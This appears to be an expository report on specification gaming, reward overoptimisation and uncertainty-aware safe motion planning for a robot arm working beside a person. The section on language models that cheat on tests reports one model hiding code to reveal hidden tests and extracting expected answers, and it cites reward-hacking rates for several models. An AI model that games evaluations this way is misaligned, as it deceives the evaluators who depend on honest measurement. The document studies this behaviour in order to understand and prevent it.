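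The theorem still applies to any part of clearance that the cost function leaves out, such as distance beyond the point where a proximity penalty reaches zero, or extra waiting when the forecast is a point prediction. Raising the weight does not protect that distance or waiting.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the proxy repeatedly, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current state. Their guarantee requires the robot to use resources efficiently and change the world slowly enough for people to react. Engineers could review the station's cost function every week, but no review is fast enough to stop an arm already moving toward someone's hands.

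### More capable agents and a highway merge

The theorem applies in the limit of full optimisation. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested optimisation short of that limit. They built nine flawed reward functions across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and in some tests also varied training time, the precision of actions or the quality of observations.

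True reward fell for five of the nine. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In their traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The trained agent controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This can raise the average speed. If nine cars travel at 100 kilometres an hour while a tenth stands still, the average is 90, which is higher than if all ten travelled at 85, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

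This failed the people on the ramp, but it didn't bring any cars closer together. It resembles the fixture case because the measured quantity left someone out and the failure appeared only when the agent became good enough to find it. An upgrade could have a similar effect on the arm. If the worker is walking back with the next bracket, a slow arm has to wait until she has loaded it and left. Faster motors might let the arm go in ahead of her, and the planner would switch from following her to cutting in front of her with no change to its cost function.

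Pan and colleagues sorted their nine rewards by the type of mistake. Four had the right terms but the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a fall in true reward. The other five measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in only part of the system, and four of them led to a fall. This fits the idea that leaving something out of a reward does more harm than giving it too little weight. But the sample is small, the researchers chose the rewards themselves, and a larger error in the weights might have done more damage.

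Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true ones, even among the actions of fully trained agents, so a positive correlation is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise. Pan and colleagues also tried to spot the bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50%.

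### Overoptimising a learned score

Best-of-$n$ sampling in language models works much like a planner that draws many candidates and keeps the best-scoring one. A model writes $n$ answers to the same question, and a reward model trained on human preferences picks one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes as $n$ grows.

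"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and 90% of the labels were used to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The experiment then selected answers by their proxy scores and checked their gold scores.

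The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. By twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on data up to $n=1{,}000$ before testing it at $n=60{,}000$, and it predicted the new results well.

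They link the constants to the forms of Goodhart's law. With normally distributed noise, the regressional form reduces the gold score below what the proxy predicts but never makes it turn downward. They expect the downturn to come mostly from the extremal form, in which the optimised answers are unlike the ones on which the proxy was trained. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show mathematically that whether optimising too hard is merely useless or actually harmful depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large, with harm more likely when the gap has a long-tailed distribution.

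The experiment also complicates Pan's result about capable agents. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model did not overoptimise more, and both peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a more capable agent doesn't always exploit a proxy further.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences with no separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall shape.

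Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. According to their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;D\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. Taken literally, 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by only 40%. The best gold scores fitted this pattern closely. A plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, though, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Optimising beyond what the data supports brings no further gain and risks a loss. A planner may face a similar limit, in that a predictor trained on a few hundred withdrawals can support less searching than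 one trained on a million. Nobody seems to have measured this for human motion.

In all these experiments, a model or simulator supplied the "true" score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the difference between what labels record and what people want.

### Language models that cheat on tests

Recent language models have shown the same failure outside purpose-built experiments. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its suite of software tasks. METR usually summarises a model's results by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

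GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

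| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. By the standard method, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A robot trial could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a separation monitor stops the arm in 90 of 1,000 cycles and the arm still finishes the job every time, the planner's success rate is 100% or 91%, depending on whether the evaluators count the interrupted cycles as successes.

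In 2022, Gao and colleagues left adversarial Goodhart out of their analysis because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. A model that writes code to reveal hidden tests seems much closer to doing this. The arm's planner can't do anything similar because it only ranks motion commands by predicted cost.

More capable models don't always cheat more. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and none by Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 88.5% and 86.2% of the tasks. Training may matter more than ability. R1-Zero was produced by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of only 0.6% on a benchmark of this kind, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The survey considers this comparison suggestive but warns against inferring a general effect of scale or pooling rates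 from different tests. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats.

### Organisations that drift towards accidents

Companies can use up their safety margins without any software. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries. The company fails economically beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third, which is the limit of acceptable performance. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, in small steps, as people experiment with better ways of working every day.

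Safety campaigns push back against commercial pressure and create a perceived boundary of safe operation some way inside the real one. Rasmussen calls the space between the two boundaries the error margin. He argues that major accidents such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge resulted from "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under commercial pressure. At Zeebrugge, people in different parts of the system made separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule. Each was trying to work cost-effectively, and none could see how the decisions combined.

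Organisations, like planners, are steadily rewarded for using up spare room, and in both cases it is uncertain where the danger begins. But a planner can reach the edge of a clearance rule in its first search, while an organisation may take years to reach the boundary, with near misses along the way that could make someone stop. Unlike the people at Zeebrugge, a planner also adds all its costs into a single sum, but that doesn't help with a cost that nobody has included.

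Both processes can occur at the same station. After six quiet months, an engineer might cut the clearance from 20 centimetres to 15 to meet a new quota, and the planner would use the extra five centimetres on the next cycle. Rasmussen also found that people often adapted to local safety improvements in ways that cancelled them out. After a new separation monitor is installed, the manager might therefore decide that the arm can run faster. Rasmussen's model is qualitative, based on accident investigations and field studies, so it gives a reason to watch for such changes but no estimate of how often they happen.

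### Is exploiting a forecast error specification gaming?

Exploiting a bad forecast can reasonably be called specification gaming. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes specification gaming as following the letter of the instructions but missing the intent. The planner's instructions are to minimise predicted cost, and a plan that exploits a bad forecast does exactly that. The designers supplied both the forecast and the cost function, so the faulty specification is theirs whichever of the two is wrong. Gao and colleagues similarly treat overoptimising a learned reward model as a special case of specification gaming.

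The case against is based on the result after the robot has moved. In the near miss at the fixture, the executed plan cost exactly what the planner had predicted. When the forecast was wrong and the arm reached the worker's hands, the true cost was far higher than predicted. The second plan failed by the designers' own formula, so it's odd to say that it gamed the formula. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses "misalignment" as the general term and lists reward hacking and differences between training and deployment as separate causes.

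Scoring the executed plan with the stated cost function is enough to classify most cases, but some depend on what counts as the real world. A few of Pan's Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level. This is specification gaming if the game is the whole task, because the agents earned the reward, but it would be model exploitation if the game were a simulator for training a real aircraft, since a real plane can't hang in the air. Learned cost functions also make the classification ambiguous. If a planner exploits an error in LeCun's critic, which predicts future cost, its plan has a low predicted cost but a high actual one.

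The choice of word matters less than the repair, and the narrower use has the advantage of keeping different repairs apart.

| Fault | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function omits clearance | A term or a limit for clearance | A more accurate forecast |
| Conflicts priced too low | A higher price | A more accurate forecast |
| Forecast wrong by the same amount for every plan | Corrected data | Less searching |
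| Search selects plans with favourable errors | Checks on doubtful predictions, or less searching | A higher price for conflicts that the planner doesn't predict |
| Forecast mistakes a correlation for an effect | Recordings in which the arm's timing varies independently of the worker's | More recordings of the usual kind |

A better forecast does little to reduce the risk of a conflict when the planner's penalty for one is too low. With a penalty equal to 100 seconds of work, halving the forecast error from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds cuts the arm's wait from 0.94 to 0.50 seconds but the risk only from 0.09% to 0.04%, because the planner uses most of the improvement to shorten the wait. Keeping the original forecast and raising the penalty to 10,000 seconds cuts the risk more than a hundredfold.

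A station can also have both faults. If the predictor understates its own error, as in the earlier forecast example, the higher price helps little until the engineers also correct the predictor's error estimate.

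## Planning with honest uncertainty about people

A planner can allow for a late worker only if it has a realistic estimate of how wrong its forecast may be. The earlier waiting-time calculation combined this estimate with a penalty for conflicts. Engineers can instead cap the probability of a conflict, widen the forecast when a person behaves unexpectedly, set the margin from past forecast errors, or plan for the worst outcomes. All of these methods can make the arm wait longer, but a bound that holds for most plans can fail for the plan the search picks.

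### Capping the chance of a conflict

A chance constraint limits the probability of a conflict to some value $\varepsilon$. The planner minimises its usual cost but rejects any plan whose predicted probability is higher. If the arm arrives $m$ seconds after the worker's predicted exit, it has to solve

$$\min_m\; m\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{worker is later than } m)\le\varepsilon$$

When her exit times follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, $m=z_\varepsilon\sigma$, where $z_\varepsilon$ is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma=0.3$ seconds and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the arm waits 0.70 seconds. Its plan takes the full 1% risk allowed because any safer plan takes longer.

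A worse forecast raises the risk if the planner uses a penalty, but not if it uses a cap. A penalty of 100 seconds of work and a risk cap of 0.09% both make the arm wait about 0.94 seconds. If the forecast's spread doubles, the planner with the penalty waits 1.74 seconds and its risk rises to 0.19%, while the planner with the cap waits about 1.9 seconds and its risk stays at 0.09%.

That holds only if the planner's calculation uses the doubled spread. The table shows what happens if the predictor reports a spread of 0.1 seconds when the true spread is 0.3 seconds.

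| Cap | Wait with the correct spread (seconds) | Wait with the reported spread (seconds) | True risk with the reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.23 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 1.12 | 0.37 | 11% |

Lowering the cap a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only halves the true risk. If the planner uses a point prediction, the arm doesn't wait under any cap above zero.

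Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, produced this failure on purpose. They simulated a wheeled robot travelling 36 metres along a corridor full of pedestrians. They made its forecasts of the pedestrians, and its estimate of its own position, either too confident or not confident enough. A conflict was any time step in which the robot came within 0.8 metres of someone. These are the results for the densest crowd:

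| Forecast of pedestrians | Estimate of own position | Predicted risk per step | Steps in conflict | Travel time | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 47.3 s | 88% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.3% | 46.7 s | 47% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 56.9 s | 95% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.8% | 47.1 s | 67% |

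When both estimates were overconfident, conflicts were more than 50 times as frequent as predicted. Widening only the pedestrian forecasts reduced conflicts slightly and helped more robots reach the goal, but trips took 20% longer. They took 35% longer in a medium crowd, a mild form of the freezing robot problem.

Widening both estimates made the robots faster again, but far fewer reached the goal. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to "probability dilution". Suppose a robot's path crosses a strip 20 centimetres wide, and the forecast puts a person in the middle of it. If the forecast's standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the probability that the person is in the strip is 68%. If it is a metre, the probability drops to 8%, so a planner that caps this probability at 10% would accept the path because the forecast is less certain. Overstating the spread is safe at the fixture, where it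 only makes the arm wait longer, but it can be unsafe when planning a path through a crowd.

The paper gives the cap as 5% in one formula and 95% in another. If the software used 95%, the cap would rarely have rejected a plan, and most of the caution would have come from a separate penalty on predicted risk. The mismatch between predicted and actual conflicts exists whichever value the software used.

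### The risk of a whole plan

Serfling and colleagues cap the risk at each time step, but a person cares whether the robot hits her at any point. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, cap the risk of the whole plan:

$$P\big(\lVert p_k-\delta_{k,j}\rVert\ge r\ \text{ for every step } k \text{ and person } j\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

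Here $p_k$ is the robot's position at step $k$, $\delta_{k,j}$ is the uncertain position of person $j$, and $r$ is the required distance. Many planners approximate this by adding up the risks of each step. If there is a 1% chance that the worker's hands stay in the way for a full second, ten steps of a tenth of a second add up to 10%, and halving the step length doubles the total. Such a planner counts the same danger many times, which can make it freeze.

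De Groot and colleagues sample possible futures from the predictor and look for a plan that avoids conflict in all of them, except a few restrictive ones that the planner may discard. At the fixture, the arm could sample 100 exit times and arrive just after the latest one. It would wait 0.75 seconds on average, with about a 1% risk of conflict.

The method's guarantee accounts for the planner having fitted its plan to those particular samples, so it applies to the chosen plan. In simulations with a mobile robot and a self-driving car, the method produced faster trips than step-by-step caps and still met its safety target. But as de Groot and colleagues point out, the guarantee is relative to the predictor's estimate of how people move. If the predicted spread is 0.1 seconds, the latest of 100 draws is only 0.25 seconds late, and the true risk is about 20%.

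### Adjusting confidence as the person moves

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the robot check its forecast against what the person does. Their predictor assumes that she is heading for a known goal and is more likely to choose actions that serve it well:

$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

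$Q(x,u)$ measures how well action $u$ serves her goal from position $x$. If $\beta$ is zero, the predictor gives every action the same probability, while a high $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the best one. Fisac and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its own model, rather than as a measure of how rational the person is, as other researchers do, because someone who walks around a spill that the robot can't see is perfectly rational.

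The robot spreads its belief $b$ over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after each observed action:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)\propto P(u\mid x;\beta)\,b(\beta)$$

When a person does something to which the model assigned a low probability, belief shifts towards low values of $\beta$, which widens the region where the robot predicts the person will be. The planner then rejects any path with a point where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%.

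A simplified version at the fixture could use two possible spreads, 0.2 seconds if the predictor suits this worker and 0.6 seconds if it doesn't. If the planner initially assigns 90% probability to the smaller spread, then with a 1% cap the arm waits 0.77 seconds. If the worker is then 0.6 seconds late on one bracket, that probability falls to 33% and the next wait is 1.30 seconds. Three withdrawals exactly on time bring the probability back up to 93%. But the wait lengthens only after a late withdrawal, so the original 0.77 seconds has to cover the first one.

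To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared adaptive confidence with two fixed settings, very high and very low confidence. When people walked straight to a goal included in the drone's model, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than either of the others and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the closest distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

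Adjusting the forecast therefore didn't measurably slow the drone in these tests. The drone that always used an uncertain forecast was no safer, perhaps because of probability dilution, although the study doesn't test this. Fisac and colleagues present the results as charts without exact figures, so the size of the safety gain is unclear. The tests used recordings of people, who couldn't react to the drone, and the predictor also assumes that people won't react.

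To save computing time, the planner treats the risk of a whole path as the risk at its most dangerous moment. Its search can therefore favour a path that spreads a high total risk over many moments. Under a 1% limit, the planner would accept a path with ten separate moments of just under 1% risk each, though the total risk could be close to 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on replanning to correct it.

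### Taking the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction replaces the predictor's estimate of its own errors with measured ones. Suppose engineers set aside $N$ recorded cycles that they didn't use to train the predictor. They work out how late the worker was in each, compared with the forecast, and sort these delays from smallest to largest. The arm's wait is the $k$th delay in the list:

$$q=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

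The chance that her next delay is no longer than $q$ is then at least $1-\alpha$. With 1,000 cycles and $\alpha=1\%$, $q$ is the 991st smallest delay, or about 0.70 seconds if her true spread is 0.3 seconds. The wait is the same even if a predictor reports a spread of 0.1 seconds, because the calculation doesn't use the reported spread. The bound also holds when the delays don't follow a bell curve.

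The guarantee requires the new cycle to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning every ordering of old and new cycles is equally likely. A new worker or a heavier bracket would break this assumption. Mistimed recordings, like those in the earlier example, would make the bound too short.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cycles. If one bracket in 20 is warped and the worker overruns the bound on a fifth of those, the overall failure rate is only 1%. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes this average guarantee, which can be obtained from recorded data alone, from one that holds for each situation the robot observes.

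Strict guarantees need a lot of data. With fewer than 99 recorded cycles, the formula for a 99% bound gives an infinite wait. Even with 1,000, the result can depend on luck. If she stays three seconds longer on about one cycle in a hundred, as in the earlier example, a thousand recordings will contain ten or more of these delays slightly more than half the time. When they do, the arm waits at least about two and a half seconds. Otherwise, it waits about one second.

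### A plan that changes how people move

If the engineers recorded the worker while an older program kept the arm well back, the recordings don't show how she behaves with the arm close behind her. She may hurry and fumble more often, or pull her hands out sooner. Using the recordings to choose a new wait can therefore change how she behaves and make the recordings out of date.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect with simulated vehicles that steer around each other. They compared a bound calibrated once with one recalibrated several times, each time on data from the latest planner. In another version, they also retrained the predictor. A miss means a vehicle left its predicted region.

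| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Two vehicles: time | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: misses | Three vehicles: time | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error bound | 43% | 6.10 s | 57% | not applicable | 8.72 s | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 7.64 s | 90.5% | 40.4% | 11.04 s | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 6.67 s | 96.5% | 11.0% | 13.29 s | 87.5% |
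| Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 6.83 s | 97% | 7.1% | 11.90 s | 97% |

With two vehicles, the one-off bound was too wide. It eliminated collisions but made successful trips 25% longer, and 9.5% of runs failed because the vehicle didn't reach its goal within 30 seconds. Recalibration removed most of the extra time. With three vehicles, the one-off bound was too narrow and missed 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. So an engineer can't assume that an outdated bound will be too wide rather than too narrow.

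The guarantee for repeated recalibration applies once the bound and the other vehicles' behaviour have stopped changing. In the three-vehicle test, the bounds from recalibration without retraining started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, recalibrate the bounds on prediction error before the robot moves. Their planner proposes a path, simulates how people would respond to it, measures the predictor's errors in that simulation, and plans again with the new bounds. In simulated crowds of ten, with the robot replanning every five steps, people stayed within these bounds 93% of the time, compared with 85% for bounds calibrated on people without a robot present. Trips took 11.1 and 11.4 seconds respectively, and the success rates were 98% and 99%.

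The target was only 75%, so the older bounds met it too. The same model of human movement controlled both the test crowd and the crowd in the planner's simulation, which gave the new method an advantage it wouldn't have with real people. Huang and colleagues expect real crowds to need more rounds of recalibration.

The guarantee for the whole crowd is much weaker than the test results. If each bound fails with probability at most $\alpha$, the chance of avoiding all $N$ people over a forecast of $T$ time steps is at least $1-\alpha NT$. With $\alpha=0.05$, ten people and five steps, this minimum is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. For a 95% guarantee, each bound could fail only 0.1% of the time. That would require wider bounds, which could leave the planner with no acceptable path. The robot then follows its last acceptable plan, and the guarantee lapses once that plan runs past the period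 the forecast covers.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for the change of plan before the robot makes it. If $q_j$ is the bound measured under plan $\pi_j$, the bound for the next plan must satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\beta_T\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

where $\beta_T$ limits how much a change in the robot's actions can change a person's path. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the confidence method.) At the fixture, suppose that moving the arm's arrival by one second can change the worker's exit by at most a quarter of a second. The arm starts with a cautious wait of 1.5 seconds, and her measured delays support 0.70. Cutting the wait to 0.70 at once would be too bold. The rule allows 0.86 seconds first and, if new recordings still support 0.70, then 0.73.

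In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian stayed inside the region this method predicted about 90% of the time, matching the target, while the region shrank. With bounds calibrated only once, the pedestrian was almost never inside the region. Leaving the region doesn't necessarily mean a collision, and many of the misses may have been harmless because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car. In a second test, with drones, every method avoided all collisions.

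The guarantee for the next plan holds only if the first bound is valid and the limit on people's reactions is correct. A worker could break that limit if a small change in the arm's timing startled her into dropping the bracket and reaching back in. The method also needs a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the calibration is good enough, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tighten $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{\ln(20)/2N}$ for $N$ recorded cycles. A 1% failure rate at the fixture therefore requires about 15,000 cycles for each new plan, or 15 shifts at a thousand brackets a shift.

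### Planning for the worst outcomes

A worst-case planner chooses the plan $r$ whose cost is lowest when the person makes the most harmful movement $h$ in some set $C$:

$$\min_r\;\max_{h\in C}\;J(r,h)$$

If $C$ includes every exit time that a bell curve allows, there is no latest exit and the arm never goes in. $C$ therefore has to leave out very unlikely delays, and conformal prediction is one way to choose the set. The vehicles and crowd robots above planned for the worst case within a conformal bound, so their longer trips and deadlocks are also measured drawbacks of worst-case planning.

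*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that one kind of risk-averse decision-maker does best by planning for the worst case within a well-chosen set. In the fixture, the choice of set changes the wait. A symmetric interval that contains 99% of exit times ends 0.77 seconds after the prediction, but half of the exits it leaves out are early and therefore harmless. A set that leaves out only the latest 1% of exits ends 0.70 seconds after it, which gives the same wait as a 1% chance constraint.

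Both the cap and this set ignore how bad the remaining 1% of cases are. A tail-risk objective counts them. The usual one is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. With waiting cost $c$ per second and a price $K$ for a conflict, it is

$$c\,m+\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{worker is later than } m)$$

as long as the probability of a conflict is at most $\varepsilon$. Minimising the average of the worst 1% therefore has the same effect as multiplying the price of a conflict by 100. With $K=100$, the arm waits 1.31 seconds instead of 0.94, the same wait as at a price of 10,000. Like that higher price, a tail-risk objective gives little protection if the predictor understates the spread.

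When the forecast includes the rare three-second delays, the same objective gives a wait of nearly four seconds. The arm would then arrive after the four-second planning horizon ends, so the planner finds no acceptable entry and holds the arm back. This hold is usually brief, because the cameras usually show her hands leaving after two seconds and the arm can enter after the next forecast. A robot in a dense crowd may never get such a clear view, so the objection about freezing is stronger there.

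### Bounds for the plan that the search picks

Suppose the arm has ten possible approaches, and a predictor that models the worker's reactions gives each its own bound on her exit time. Each bound is correct 90% of the time and far too short the other 10%, which makes the approach look fast. The planner picks the approach with the shortest bound. If the errors are independent, at least one of the ten bounds is too short 65% of the time, and the planner then picks an approach whose bound is wrong. The chosen plan's bound therefore fails 65% of the time, although each bound on its own fails only 10% of the time. If all ten are wrong on the same occasions, the failure rate stays at 10%.

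*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that choosing the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate the guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) connects this problem to the optimiser's curse. The methods differ in what they require to cover the chosen plan.

| Method | When its bound covers the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Whole-plan chance constraint, including sampled futures | The predictor's probabilities are right and don't depend on the plan |
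| Confidence-aware prediction | Not reliably, because it can understate the risk of a whole path |
| One conformal bound for every plan | People move the same way whatever the robot does, and as they did in the recordings |
| Repeated recalibration | The plan and people's behaviour have stopped changing |
| Recalibration with an allowance for the next plan | The first bound is valid and people's reactions stay within the assumed limit |
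| Separate conformal bounds, shortest chosen | Only with a further correction |
| Worst case within a set | The set itself covers the chosen plan |
| Tail-risk objective | The predictor's probabilities are right for that plan |

A single bound stays valid when the planner chooses among plans, because her exit time is either within it or not, whichever plan the arm follows. Separate bounds for each approach need a correction, and the simplest is to make each one strict enough that all of them probably hold at once. To keep the total failure rate for ten approaches at 10%, each bound may fail only 1% of the time. If her spread is 0.3 seconds, the stricter bound raises the arm's wait from 0.38 to 0.70 seconds. For a thousand approaches, the wait is 1.12 seconds, but each approach would need at least 9,999 recordings of its own.

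Other corrections need less data but solve a narrower problem. Hegazy and colleagues use a stable selection rule, and *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) picks the narrowest set during calibration while preserving the average guarantee. Both are mainly about choosing between prediction models, whereas a robot also chooses between plans that people may react to differently. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) comes closer by requiring a valid set for every possible action in each observed situation. The planner can then choose any action based on what it observes, and the set for that action is still valid. However, ordinary conformal calibration doesn't provide this stronger guarantee.

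People can introduce the same bias by hand. If a manager sees that the 99% bound makes the arm too slow and switches to whichever level gives an acceptable wait, the new level's guarantee no longer holds. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows this choice by using bounds valid for all levels at once.

Engineers can test for selection by counting bound failures only on the plans the arm executed. A 99% bound should fail about ten times in a thousand cycles. If the worker overruns it 30 times on executed plans but about ten times on plans picked at random, the search is selecting plans whose bounds are too short.

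## Limits that the planner cannot trade away

A statistical bound on the worker's movements can fail for the very plan that the planner picks. Engineers can avoid this by enforcing a limit that depends on neither the plan's cost nor a forecast of what the worker will probably do. A safety filter is a component outside the planner that overrides any command it cannot show to be safe. It typically relies on a bound on how fast people can move and a model of how the robot stops.

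### Raising the price of a second

With a proximity penalty of $0.1/d$ and a waiting cost of 1 per second, the arm at the fixture leaves a 30-centimetre gap. Suppose the station falls behind on an order, and an engineer raises the waiting cost without changing any safety setting.

| Cost of a second | Gap with the proximity penalty | Chance of a conflict with a fixed penalty of 100 | Gap under a 20-centimetre rule |
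|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cm | 0.09% | 20 cm |
| 10 | 9 cm | 1.1% | 20 cm |
| 100 | 5 cm | 23% | 20 cm |

The time term has grown enough to outweigh both penalties, which are terms in the same sum. The 20-centimetre rule still holds because the planner rejects any plan that breaks it, however low the plan's total cost. A manager who wants a smaller gap has to change the rule, and colleagues are more likely to question that than a change to the penalty for each second.

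A minimum-distance rule is still weak if the planner checks it only against predicted distances. To be dependable, the rule has to hold for every position the worker's hands could be in.

### Always keeping a way to stop

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built such a filter for a robot arm that learns by trial and error. The learned policy chooses new target joint angles every 200 milliseconds. The filter, which they call a safety shield, checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, so it can respond to a sudden movement before the policy makes its next choice.

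Each check starts from the measured positions of the person's joints. The shield assumes that every joint can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. It then computes the person's reachable set, which is everywhere her body could be before the robot comes to rest. The shield builds this set from capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap.

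The shield then predicts how the arm would move if it took one more step along its intended path and braked to a standstill. If the arm's capsules never overlap hers before it stops, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. The arm starts at rest and never takes a step without a verified way to stop afterwards, so nothing the policy proposes can make the arm break the limit.

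The example arm from the separation calculation takes 0.4 seconds to react and stop from 1.0 metre per second. In that time it travels 25 centimetres, and the worker's hands could move 80 centimetres. With 10 centimetres added for measurement errors, an arm heading straight for her hands has to begin stopping 1.15 metres away. At half the speed the distance is 0.69 metres, and an arm that is barely moving can come within 30 centimetres. Her hands are not 30 centimetres from the fixture until about 2.28 seconds, so the arm can't arrive sooner, however much weight the planner gives to saving time. If she stays longer, the arm has to stay back because the limit depends on her measured position.

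The check tracks both the person and the arm until the arm stops, so it also covers an arm that sweeps sideways in front of her. The speed formula of Faroni and colleagues was too lenient in that case. The check guarantees that the arm will be stationary before any contact, but someone could still walk into it.

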